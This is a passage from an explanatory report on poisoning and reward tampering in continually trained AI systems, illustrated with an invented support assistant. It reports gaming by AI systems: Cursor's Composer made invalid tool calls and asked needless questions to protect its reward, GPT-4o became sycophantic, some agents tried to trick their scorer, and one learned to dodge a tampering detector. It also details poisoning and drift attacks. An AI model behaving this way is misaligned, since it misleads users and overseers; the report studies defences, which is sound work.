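Suppose G is 5 and B is 1. If the pushes are all unrelated, μ is 0 and the condition rules out any attack with 24 swaps or fewer. If two of them line up exactly, μ is 1 and the condition rules out only attacks with four or fewer. The guarantee is therefore weaker for datasets with many near-identical comparisons, which could easily include a batch of ratings from a week when many users are asking about the same faulty kettle. When the condition isn't met, this proof can't rule out an attack, but there may not be one.

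Researchers tested two search methods on 50 real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, in a small trial built so that a seven-swap attack existed. Both methods found all seven swaps, the faster one in about a seventh of a millisecond. However, the researchers trained a simplified model, not a chatbot. In more complex models, the effect of a swap generally depends on the current weights, which makes an attack harder to plan.

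Yang and colleagues also cite earlier theoretical work in which the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. This seems to contradict Hillel's finding that 100 examples worked even among 10,000 honest ones. The attackers' goals may explain the difference. An attacker who wants to move all of a model's behaviour to a chosen target must outweigh honest feedback on every subject, whereas planting one claim only requires outweighing the feedback on that subject.

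### Gaps in how the system records feedback

A reward signal can also go wrong when every user is honest, because training increases whatever the company's software happens to count. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give an unusually frank account of this at Cursor, whose coding model Composer learns from its users' behaviour. Each round of the loop works like this:

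1. Software in the user's editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Cursor's data systems turn these responses, drawn from billions of tokens of use, into reward signals.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs test suites on the new checkpoint to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts collecting responses to it.

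A round takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the model that Cursor is about to adjust. Older data would make it more likely that training pushes a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. Edits from the retrained version stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error, but they suggest that the loop brings modest improvements.

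Composer also learned to cheat in the same loop. It often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward.

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time. An honest attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken call scores 0, so training favours it even though it gives the user no help. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then score −1, and an honest attempt would again be the better choice.

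A less obvious problem was that Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could lower its reward, while asking a question instead could not. Users want a coding tool to ask when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions. But however many questions Composer asked, the reward function would never make another one worse than an edit, and without intervention the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward function until the rate stabilised.

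The support assistant has a much larger gap of this kind, because 19,000 of its 20,000 daily conversations end without a rating. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 ratings are bad. If the assistant learns to ask difficult customers so many questions that 100 of the 200 who would have left bad ratings give up first, the bad share falls from 20% to about 11%, though nobody has received better help. The company could catch this by tracking how many customers leave without rating, separately for each kind of problem, and by having staff read a random sample of unrated conversations. It should also decide how to score abandoned conversations, because leaving them out of the training data is also a choice about how much they count.

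Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to keep cheating. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the simulation contradicts that score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object if they can't, so each attempt at cheating becomes a kind of bug report. They add that the reward must capture what users want.

Cursor's own examples only partly support its argument. A user whose request ended in a broken tool call had presumably noticed that something was wrong, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the evidence never reached training. Real users also received the needless questions, and the editing rate kept falling until staff noticed it on a chart and stepped in. Users' reactions are useful only if the company records them, and someone also has to check measurements that aren't part of the reward.

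Coding is also a favourable case. A programmer finds out fairly soon whether the code runs, and most of Composer's users respond to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent, and to cover a complete result, as agents take on longer tasks. The argument would be weaker still for a product whose users can't tell a good answer from a bad one, or prefer the bad one.

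### Users who prefer the wrong answer

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes to the model, had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had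 looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

The checks before release missed the problem. The model generally did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests liked it, as users would be expected to if it flattered them. The A/B tests also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, as the training did, so they had the same weakness. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the quantitative results and released it.

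OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it saw that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the A/B tests look good.

Nobody attacked ChatGPT, and the people who rated it were presumably honest. Additional honest ratings would have made the problem worse, and a cap on ratings per account would have had no effect. Cursor's argument about real users also does not hold here, because users were rewarding the fault.

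Operators of a system that updates faster would have had less time to notice the problem before the next update. About four days passed between the start of the release and the start of the rollback. In that time the support assistant would have had four nightly updates, and a system on Cursor's schedule about 19. Each new version would have learned partly from ratings of the flattering version before it.

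OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. For the support assistant, that could mean checking whether a customer came back with the same problem within a week. A pleasant but wrong answer might get five stars on Monday and an angry message on Thursday. Using this check makes the assistant slower to adapt, because the company running it has to wait a week to learn how good an answer was. The company could keep using the star ratings in the meantime, as long as later evidence can override them.

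### Systems that can reach their own reward record

In the cases so far, the software recorded the ratings as people gave them, except where someone with access swapped the labels. An AI system might also change the recorded ratings or the program that computes the reward from them.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the observed reward, which is the number the learning system receives. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. A robot that learns only from those readings will learn to stand in the shower.

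They proved that no learning method can solve this if the corruption may take any form. In one possible world, every situation has a true reward between 0 and 1. In its mirror image, a true reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1 and so on, and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are the same. The system can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to exactly t, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other. In its worst case, every method therefore falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst method would.

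For the support assistant, this means that analyzing the ratings log cannprove that the log is accurate. If a program has been changing one-star ratings to five-star ones, logs of excellent and terrible service might look alike. Knowing that only a few situations are corrupt is not enough either. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases with only two corrupt situations in which even a system that tries to work out the true reward does almost as badly as possible, because it has no data about which readings to distrust.

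The solution is to let the system learn about one situation while it is in another. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, two situations each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the readings taken there. An ordinary learner reads each reward only in its own situation. If it reads 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also be 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, since either reading might be false. If the system can instead read both rewards from each situation, and gets 0 and 1 both times, those must be the true rewards, because at least one of the situations gives correct readings.

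If at most q sources are corrupt, a majority vote among more than 2q sources must give the true reward, so the company needs three sources if one might be corrupt and five if two might be. One source is enough if it is certain to be safe. For the support assistant, the three sources could be the customer's rating, a record of whether the customer came back with the same problem, and a staff member's opinion of the conversation.

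The proof requires all the honest sources to agree, but in practice they often don't. A customer may give one star to a correct answer because she dislikes the policy. The limit on corrupt sources is also easy to exceed without noticing. If all three records sit in one database, an attacker with one stolen password can corrupt all of them, and the vote then gives no protection.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) deals more specifically with systems that interfere with their own reward, and leaves out those that merely game a badly designed one. Composer's broken tool calls would therefore not count as tampering, since Composer exploited the scoring rules without changing them.

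Tampering can affect the function that computes the reward or the information that goes into it. In some versions of *Super Mario*, for example, a certain sequence of moves lets the player run arbitrary code, which a capable system could in principle use to set its own score. Interfering with the feedback that trains a reward function also counts as tampering with the function. As an example of tampering with the input, suppose the support company began to score unrated conversations with a program that reads the assistant's closing summary. The assistant could then raise its score, without changing the program, by writing that the customer went away happy.

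Everitt and colleagues offer a test that an operator can apply on paper. A system has an incentive to cause an event if it can do so and the event would raise its observed reward. The operator draws an arrow from each of the system's possible actions to each thing that action affects, then follows the arrows to see which lead to the reward. If no chain of arrows runs from the system's actions through the ratings log to the reward, the system has no incentive to tamper with the log. If there is such a chain, tampering is possible but not certain.

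Everitt and colleagues thought that most systems at the time could not tamper seriously. More recently, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarised an inquiry with the evaluation group METR into OpenAI agents that had hacked the company Hugging Face. It reported that the agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored them.

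The remedy is mostly ordinary access control. The support assistant doesn't need permission to write to the ratings log, the scoring program or the scripts that select its training data, so the company should make sure it has none, including through any tool that runs code. A scoring program should read the original conversation instead of the assistant's account of it. These measures reduce adaptability very little, since the assistant learns nothing useful from being able to change its own ratings or scores. They are therefore a better tradeoff than caps on ratings or a week's delay.

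Access control can't remove every way to corrupt the reward, because the customer is part of the process that produces it. An assistant may also get better ratings by wearing customers down until they expect very little. Revoking permissions can't prevent this, so researchers have looked for ways to train a system that gains nothing from influencing its own feedback.

### Feedback on actions the system didn't take

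*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes one such method. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one, asks a supervisor how good the other would be, and trains only on that answer. If the executed action corrupts the feedback, the corruption affects the score of whichever action the supervisor happened to be judging.

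Suppose the system can either help the customer or tamper with the record. The supervisor would score helping at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering also adds 10 to the score recorded at that step. In ordinary training, helping earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the system learns to tamper.

Suppose a system trained with decoupled approval starts by choosing helping half the time and tampering half the time. Tampering then adds 10 to half of all scores, whichever option the supervisor was judging. On average, helping scores 1 + 5 = 6 and tampering scores 0 + 5 = 5. Helping still scores 1 more than tampering, as it would with uncorrupted scores, so training favours helping.

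The method fails if tampering raises only the scores of tampering itself. Helping then scores 1 on average and tampering scores 5, so the system learns to tamper. But if it tampered less than 10% of the time to begin with, the average bonus would be below 1 and helping would still score higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee still holds in cases like this when tampering is rare enough, but they didn't prove it. Their proof covers only corruption that adds the same amount to every score, and they admit that this is too strong an assumption for many real settings.

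The method's test environment is a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing a block. The table shows results after training for ordinary agents and for the versions of the method that use policy gradients, a common training technique.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
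|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that it couldn't alter, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval rather than decoupling. An approval score already accounts for an action's later consequences, so the agent only has to look one step ahead and gains nothing by going out of its way to reach the blocks. It still tampered when it happened to pass them. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of the agent that couldn't gain from tampering, which presumably knocked into the blocks by accident. In a second set of experiments, which trained agents with Q-learning instead, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

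Using the tampering detector was worse than using none. The detector, a neural network, had caught every episode of tampering by an agent it hadn't seen before. But once its output became part of the reward, the agent being trained learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system, in addition to any use in training. An operator would do well to keep at least one detector out of training, so that the system doesn't learn what that detector misses.

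These results come from agents in a game. Most were trained in two separate runs, and each run took roughly 100 million steps. The approval came from a program that had learned from the true rewards, so it was far more reliable and much cheaper than a person would be. People may also find it harder to judge an action that never happened, because they have to imagine what would have followed.

The support company could try a version of this by having the assistant draft two replies to some messages. It would send one to the customer, show the other to a member of staff, and train only on the staff member's verdict. An assistant that pressed customers for five stars would gain nothing, because their ratings wouldn't be used in these examples. But customers can't rate a reply they never received, so the company would have to pay staff for every judgement, and might get 50 a day instead of 1,000.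 Staff will also hear about a fault in the new kettle later than the people who bought it. The company should probably rely on staff to judge how the assistant treats people, and on customers for news about the products.

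## Choosing how fast the system should learn

If several customers say that the new kettle leaks, the invented support assistant can warn everyone after three reports or wait for three hundred. An early warning helps the next customer if the reports are true and misleads them if they are false. The operator controls how fast the system learns through several settings: how far one night's training moves the weights, how many nights of ratings go into a batch, how often updates run, and how many reports it takes to change a memory entry. A running average shows most of the consequences of learning faster or slower.

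### Fast and slow running averages

Suppose the assistant tells customers how long delivery takes, going by what other customers report. Every night it revises its estimate:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × the day's average report

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a larger a means faster learning. Suppose delivery has always taken 4 days, but the company changes courier and it now takes 14. Each night multiplies the gap between the estimate and the truth by 1 − a, so after n nights (1 − a)ⁿ of the original gap remains. With a = 0.1, the assistant closes 90% of the gap in 22 nights, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. With a = 0.01, it needs about 230 nights.

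Suppose delivery still takes 4 days and an attacker wants the assistant to say 14. If the attacker supplies every report for five nights, the estimate moves 41% of the way (1 − 0.9⁵) at the faster speed, to 8.1 days, and 4.9% of the way at the slower speed, to 4.5 days. But if the attacker supplies 10% of the reports every night, the average report is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 5 days, and the estimate ends up at 5 days whatever the speed, though it takes longer to get there with a smaller a.

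| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Nights to close 90% of a genuine change | 22 | About 230 |
| Shift after an attacker controls all the data for five nights | 41% | 4.9% |
| Eventual shift if an attacker controls 10% of the data indefinitely | 10% | 10% |
| Nights to undo 90% of a shift once the attack stops | 22 | About 230 |

Slow learning therefore limits the damage from a burst of false data, but it does little against poisoning spread over a long period, and it makes recovery slower. The five-night attack leaves the faster assistant much further from the truth than the slower one, but from the 23rd night after the attack, the faster assistant is closer.

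Slow learning doesn't reduce the total error from a burst either. One night of false data adds an error of a, then a(1 − a), then a(1 − a)² and so on, and these add up to 1 whatever the value of a. The five-night attack therefore causes the equivalent of five nights of completely wrong answers at either speed. A genuine change causes the equivalent of 1/a such nights, which is 10 at the faster speed and 100 at the slower.

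Slow learning is the better choice when a large error does disproportionate harm. Hardly anyone will mind being told 4.5 days instead of 4, but a customer who is told 8.1 may cancel the order. The case for slow learning is even clearer for yes-or-no facts, because the assistant's answer changes only when the estimate passes halfway. An attacker who controls all the data needs 7 nights to flip the answer at a = 0.1 and 69 nights at a = 0.01. An attacker who controls 10% of the data never flips it.

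The number of updates matters as much as the size of each one. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, 22 updates take less than five days. Model weights are also more complicated than an average, and the 10% ceiling doesn't apply to backdoors, which Souly and colleagues planted with a tiny share of the training data.

### Keeping or discarding old data

A system could also learn more slowly as it ages, by giving equal weight to everything it has ever seen. This makes tampering very difficult, but correcting the system becomes almost as difficult. After a year of data, it would need nine more years to adjust 90% of the way to a genuine change.

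Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much protection old data gives against tampering. They studied a security filter that represents each web request as a point in space and calculates the centre of the requests it has accepted. If a new request lies more than a distance r from the centre, the filter flags it as an anomaly. Otherwise, it accepts the request and updates the centre. An attacker who wants the filter to accept a harmful request from outside this boundary sends harmless requests that lie just inside it, on the side nearest the harmful one. Each harmless request moves the centre slightly towards the harmful one, so the attacker can place the next one further out.

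Let D be how far the centre must move, measured in multiples of r, and n the number of requests the filter started with. If the attacker supplies all the new data, the number of requests they need is:

- **at least n × (eᴰ − 1)** if the filter keeps everything
- **n × D** if each new request always gets a weight of 1/n, which is the running average again with a = 1/n

The first grows exponentially with distance, while the second grows only in proportion to it. But the two are almost the same for nearby targets, as the figures for n = 1,000 show.

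| Distance the centre must move | Requests needed, everything kept | Requests needed, fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.179 | 196 | 179 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |

The real attacks that Kloft and Laskov tested were all near the top of this table. They recorded 2,950 ordinary web requests and used a standard security-testing tool to generate 20 kinds of attack. The furthest target, an exploit of Microsoft's IIS web server, required a movement of 0.179. Keeping all the old data would have increased the effort needed for that attack by only about 10%, and would have left the filter barely able to adapt to changes in its traffic.

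Kloft and Laskov tried a more selective way to discard old data, in which each new request replaces the stored one most similar to it. This should preserve variety, but it didn't help, because the attacker's progress was still proportional to the number of requests sent. On the real traffic, no attack had to replace more than 35% of the original data.

Limiting the attacker's share of the data made much more difference. If a fraction v of the new data comes from the attacker and the filter accepts all the honest requests, the centre's average displacement never exceeds v/(1 − v), however long the attack lasts and however fast the system learns. For the IIS exploit, v/(1 − v) must reach 0.179, so the attacker needs 15.2% of the traffic. In simulations the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The lowest share needed for any of the exploits was 5.5%.

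As the centre moves, the filter starts rejecting some honest requests, so the attacker's share of the accepted requests grows. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the filter reload a safe earlier state and stop learning for a while if its false-alarm rate, the proportion of honest requests it flags, exceeds a set limit. With that limit at 0.5%, an attacker with 10% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.117, compared with 0.111 in the simpler calculation. The operator needs enough honest traffic to measure the false-alarm rate, so they suggest holding new data back first, for example for 24 hours.

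The formula applies to each subject separately. If one person supplies 10 of the 12 first-day ratings about the new kettle, v is 83% and the limit rises to 5, far beyond anything in the experiments.

### What false ratings cost

Ratings also determine which of several answers the assistant comes to prefer. Researchers study this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly picks one of K options and sees a reward only for the one it picked. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always picking the best option. Suppose the assistant has five ways to explain how to descale the kettle, and each rating counts as a reward between 0 and 1.

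Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, added an attacker with a corruption budget, C. In each round the attacker can alter the rewards before the learner sees one, and the largest alteration in that round counts towards C. Changing a perfect rating to the worst possible one in each of 100 rounds uses up a budget of 100.

Standard methods fail badly here. One of them tries every option in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse than another. It decides after a short trial period, so an attacker who falsifies the few ratings collected in that period can get the best explanation dropped.

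Lykouris and colleagues run several learners side by side at different speeds. The fastest settles quickly on an option, while each slower learner handles a smaller random sample of rounds and so is exposed to only a small part of the corruption. When a slower learner rules out an option, the faster ones drop it too. The system can therefore act on early evidence and correct itself later, and the method doesn't require knowing the amount of corruption, C, in advance.

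The earlier bound on regret multiplies the corruption by the regret from learning on clean data. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives a bound that adds them instead. If the best of five explanations beats each of the others by 0.1 and the corruption C is 100, the earlier bound is about 5 × 100 × 40 = 20,000, while the later one is about 5 × 100 + 40 = 540. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful mainly for comparison.

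The BARBAR method works in periods that get longer and longer. In each period it tries the options that seem better more often, but it never drops any of them for good. It bases its estimates only on ratings from the previous period. False ratings can mislead it for a period, but honest ratings in the next period correct its estimates. Forgetting improves integrity here because old poisoned ratings don't affect the system indefinitely.

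The constants in BARBAR's formal guarantee are too conservative to use unchanged. With five options, a planned run of a million ratings and a 5% chance of failure, they make the first period about 50,000 ratings long, so the support assistant would spend 50 days trying all five explanations equally before favouring any.

No method can completely remove the harm from corrupted data, because in this setting learning quickly provably conflicts with resisting tampering. Lykouris and colleagues proved that if a learner's regret grows only logarithmically on clean data, there are cases in which an attacker with a corruption budget of roughly C can cause regret of roughly C. This happens because an efficient learner spends very few trials on options that look bad, so an attacker has to falsify only those few. A learner can protect itself by trying bad options more often, but then it performs worse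 when nobody is attacking.

Regret from corruption also grows with the complexity of what the system learns. In linear bandits, the learner predicts rewards from d features of each option, such as its length or tone. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) reports that the unavoidable regret includes a term of about d × C, which the best known methods now match. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves that not knowing C can also add regret for a seller who is learning what price to charge and wants a guarantee that holds with high probability.

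We can learn little about adaptability from these results, because they compare the learner with a single option that stays best throughout. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of building work that makes a restaurant temporarily less pleasant, and count the resulting bad reviews as corruption. But those reviews are correct for someone choosing a restaurant that week. Methods for rewards that really change can also handle corruption, though *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that their guarantees are weaker because they have to allow for more possibilities.

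### When an attack looks like a genuine change

Suppose customers' reports are the assistant's only evidence about delivery times. In one world, the company has a slow new courier and customers truthfully report 14 days. In another, delivery still takes 4 days, but an attacker who controls all the reports claims 14. The reports are identical, so any learning method gives the same estimate in both worlds, and that estimate must be wrong by at least 5 days in one of them. Everitt and colleagues reached the same kind of result using mirror-image worlds in which corrupted rewards looked exactly like real ones.

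Learning more slowly doesn't help the assistant tell an attack from honest reports. If the attack stops after five nights, a slow system will have avoided most of the damage, but only because it would also have ignored five nights of honest reports.

An attacker who controls only part of the data can hide or imitate small changes. Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, studied a series of numbers whose average occasionally jumps, while an attacker replaces up to a fraction ε of the data with any values. If σ is the ordinary spread of the genuine data, no method can reliably locate jumps smaller than roughly σ√ε. For star ratings with a spread of 1 star and 10% false data, that is about 0.3 stars, give or take a constant factor. Waiting longer doesn't lower this limit, although it would reveal ever smaller jumps if all the data were genuine.

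Larger jumps are detectable if the attacker controls less than half the data and enough time passes between jumps. Li and Yu's method compares the data before and after each moment using robust averages, which a few extreme values can't move far. They tested it on nearly four years of air-pollution readings from Beijing, with and without false data that imitated a jump in January 2020. An existing robust method found two changes in the original readings but only the false jump in the altered ones. Li and Yu's method found the same two changes in both versions.

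Attackers can also exploit a change that is already under way. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes false data that contradicts a genuine change to slow the system's adaptation, or exaggerates it so that the system overshoots. When the courier slows down, an attacker could keep reporting 4 days. An operator who looks only for sudden jumps would miss this, because the attack keeps the estimate where it was.

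### Poisoning over many rounds of training

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) asked which attacks a continually trained model can survive. Their model receives data in batches and can't return to earlier ones. Each update fits the weights to the new batch, with a penalty for moving them away from their previous values. The defender sets the size of the penalty, which can differ between directions of change. For a model with a single weight and a penalty H, the update is a running average with a = 1/(1 + H), so the penalty determines the learning speed.

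The attacker knows the model and the current batch. Hu and Duan classify attacks by three properties:

- **Frequency.** A frequent attack poisons a constant proportion of batches, while an infrequent one poisons a fixed number however long training continues.
- **Size.** An attack is bounded if the allowed distortion per batch grows more slowly than the number of batches, and unbounded if it grows at least as fast.
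- **Direction.** A shifted attack pushes the data consistently one way. A non-shifted attack adds noise that averages out to zero.

| Attack | Can the model still approach the right answer? |
|---|---|
| Frequent, bounded, shifted | No guarantee is possible |
| Frequent, unbounded, shifted or not | No guarantee is possible |
| Infrequent, unbounded, shifted or not | Yes, with a check that compares successive batches |
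| Frequent, bounded, not shifted | Yes, and faster if the penalty allows for the attack |

The proof for frequent shifted attacks uses the running average and considers an attacker who adds the same amount, Δ, to every batch. After T batches, the fraction of the starting error that remains is the product of all the factors (1 − a). If that product doesn't shrink to zero, the model never fully corrects its starting error, even on clean data. If it does, the average estimate under attack ends up wrong by exactly Δ. A defender who can vary only the learning speed therefore can't prevent this error without also preventing the model from learning fully from clean data.

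This proof applies only to attackers who poison every batch and to methods that learn through this kind of penalty. A system that took the median of its batches could do much better against an attacker who poisons one in ten. But when every batch carries the same false shift, the data look the same as they would after a genuine change, and no method can tell the two apart without other information.

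Averaging T batches can reduce the variance of the noise by a factor of T at most. If the noise is unbounded, an attacker can increase its variance in proportion to T, which cancels the reduction, so the error never disappears.

#### Task-to-task verification

When attacks are infrequent, a defender who rejects every update that moves the weights unusually far may block good batches that would repair a corrupted model, as well as bad batches that would corrupt a good one. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification distinguishes these cases by combining the last two updates so that the model's older state cancels out.

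In the delivery example with a = 0.1, the score is the difference between the last two nights' reports. Suppose an earlier attack has left the estimate at 8 days, and the next two nights' reports are honest and both 4. The estimate moves to 7.6 and then to 7.24. These are big steps, but the score is 0 because the two reports match, so the system lets the repair continue. If one night's report is 4 and the next is 14, the score is 10. The system then discards both updates, because it has no way to identify the bad batch, and restores the model it had before them.

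Hu and Duan derive a theoretical threshold for the score, but in practice they compare each score with recent ones. In one experiment, the system raised an alarm when the score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five. With the theoretical threshold, the final error is at most proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned batches and T is the total number of batches. This limit is 25 times as high for ten poisoned batches as for two, and it halves if the total doubles.

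The check catches brief disturbances, but it can't distinguish a sustained attack from a real lasting change. In the delivery example, if an attacker reports 14 days every night, the score is high only on the first night. The system discards two updates, then learns the false value because the later nights agree with each other. A genuine slowdown to 14 days would produce the same alarm and the same two lost updates.

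#### Experiments and their limits

Hu and Duan tested the check on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They shuffled each collection's 50,000 training images, split them into 100 batches of 500 and poisoned 10 batches. For CIFAR-100 they trained only the final layer of an existing image model, and the attack added 10 to every number describing each image. For CIFAR-10 they trained a small network from scratch.

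The check detected every poisoned batch in both tests. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model, while two standard continual-learning methods without the check improved more slowly. Their CIFAR-100 accuracy curves still looked fairly steady, so an operator watching only those curves would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

Checking batches is useless against frequent noise without a consistent direction, because the system might have to reject all of them. Hu and Duan instead raise the penalty in the directions where the attacker's noise would move the model most. With every CIFAR-100 batch poisoned, their method improved faster than EWC, a standard method that penalises changes to weights important for earlier data. iCaRL, which replays stored examples, had done better than EWC against the ten shifted batches because its stored examples were clean, but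 it did worse against constant noise. An operator can't count on one method to be best against both attacks, and usually won't know which to expect.

None of these experiments included a genuine change in the data. Every batch was a random sample of the same images, so any large difference between batches had to come from an attack. The tests can't show how often the check would wrongly reject data that reflects a new product or policy. The attack on CIFAR-100 was also crude, and a gradual one would have been harder to spot.

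The formal guarantee is narrower still, because it assumes a linear model, one correct answer for all batches and an attacker who alters only the labels. It also uses a penalty that grows as data accumulates, so the model learns more and more slowly, which works only if the correct answer does not change. The full check stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights, or more than 10²⁰ for a model with 7 billion. Hu and Duan describe a less demanding approximation, which they used for the detection tests, but they leave large networks to future work.

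### Can better evidence remove the conflict?

All these impossibility results assume that the system has only data the attacker can reach. The support company usually has other data too, such as its courier's tracking records, which would show 14 days in one of the two possible worlds and 4 in the other. If the assistant takes its delivery estimate from those records, it can follow a genuine change within a day and ignore any number of false reports. Provenance can also help, for instance by revealing that 50 reports came from one source.

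The tracking records then become a target, but the company can protect one database much more easily than it can vet thousands of customers. The problem remains for subjects that have no such records, such as leaks in the new kettle.

Even then, the company can collect evidence that the attacker doesn't control. It could phone ten customers picked at random from its sales records, instead of relying on whoever chose to complain. If half the kettles leak, the chance that none of the ten has a leaking one is about 1 in 1,000. If 10% leak, the chance is 35%, so the company would have to call more people. Smaller changes therefore take longer to confirm, but they are usually less urgent.

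Fast learning can also be a defence, since a system that learns quickly also recovers quickly. The running average and BARBAR both support this. But the system recovers only if the attack stops and honest data on the same subject follows. Fast learning won't remove a backdoor whose trigger never appears in ordinary conversations, and it won't help a customer who has already acted on a wrong answer.

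Fast learning and tamper resistance conflict only for certain data. The conflict is most severe when outsiders are the only source of that data, one of them could supply most of the reports, and the company can't check the reports quickly.

### A rule for each type of data

The operator should choose a learning speed for each type of data rather than one for the whole system. It can start by checking whether the data type has a source that outsiders can't edit. If it does, the system should learn from that source as soon as the source changes, and treat contradictory reports from customers as a reason to check the source.

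If there is no such source, the operator needs to estimate how many nights an attack could run unnoticed, and decide how large a shift is tolerable and how soon the system must follow a genuine change. These figures give a range for a. Suppose an attacker could supply all the data for five nights, the largest tolerable shift is 20%, and the system must close 90% of a genuine change in 60 nights. The attack limit requires 1 − (1 − a)⁵ to be at most 0.2, so a can be at most about 0.044. The deadline requires (1 − a)⁶⁰ to be at most 0.1, so a must be at least about 0.038. A value of 0.04 satisfies both.

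With a deadline of 30 nights, a would have to be at least 0.074, and no speed would satisfy both requirements, so the operator would have to change something else. If a cap on each source kept the attacker to half the data, the attack limit would rise to 0.097, making a 30-night deadline possible. If the attacker could never supply more than 10% of the data, the shift would stay below 20% at any speed. Noise would then be the main reason to learn slowly, because a running average with a = 0.1 passes on about 23% of the random variation in each night's data, compared with 7% at a = 0.01.

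These calculations suit facts and preferences that behave roughly like averages. For the weights of a language model they are only a starting point, and the operator should measure how far a batch of deliberately false ratings moves a test copy of the model. For the support assistant, the choices might look like this:

| What the assistant learns | Main evidence | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Refund period | Help page that two employees can edit | At once from the page, never from customers |
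| Delivery time | Courier's tracking records | Daily from the records; customers' reports only prompt a check |
| Faults in a new product | Customers' reports, then calls to random buyers | A temporary, cautiously worded note the same day; a permanent one after the calls |
| Which explanations are clear | Ratings from many customers | Over about two months, or faster once caps limit each customer's share |
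| When to refuse a request or pass it to staff | Written company policy | Only when staff change the policy |

The system handles reports about the kettle at two speeds because a short-lived note is easy to withdraw. A note that some customers have reported leaks and that the company is checking is true even if the reports turn out to be false. If the note expires after three days unless staff renew it, an attacker gains little from planting it, and customers with a leaking kettle get a warning on the first day.

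## Checking data and updates before they take effect

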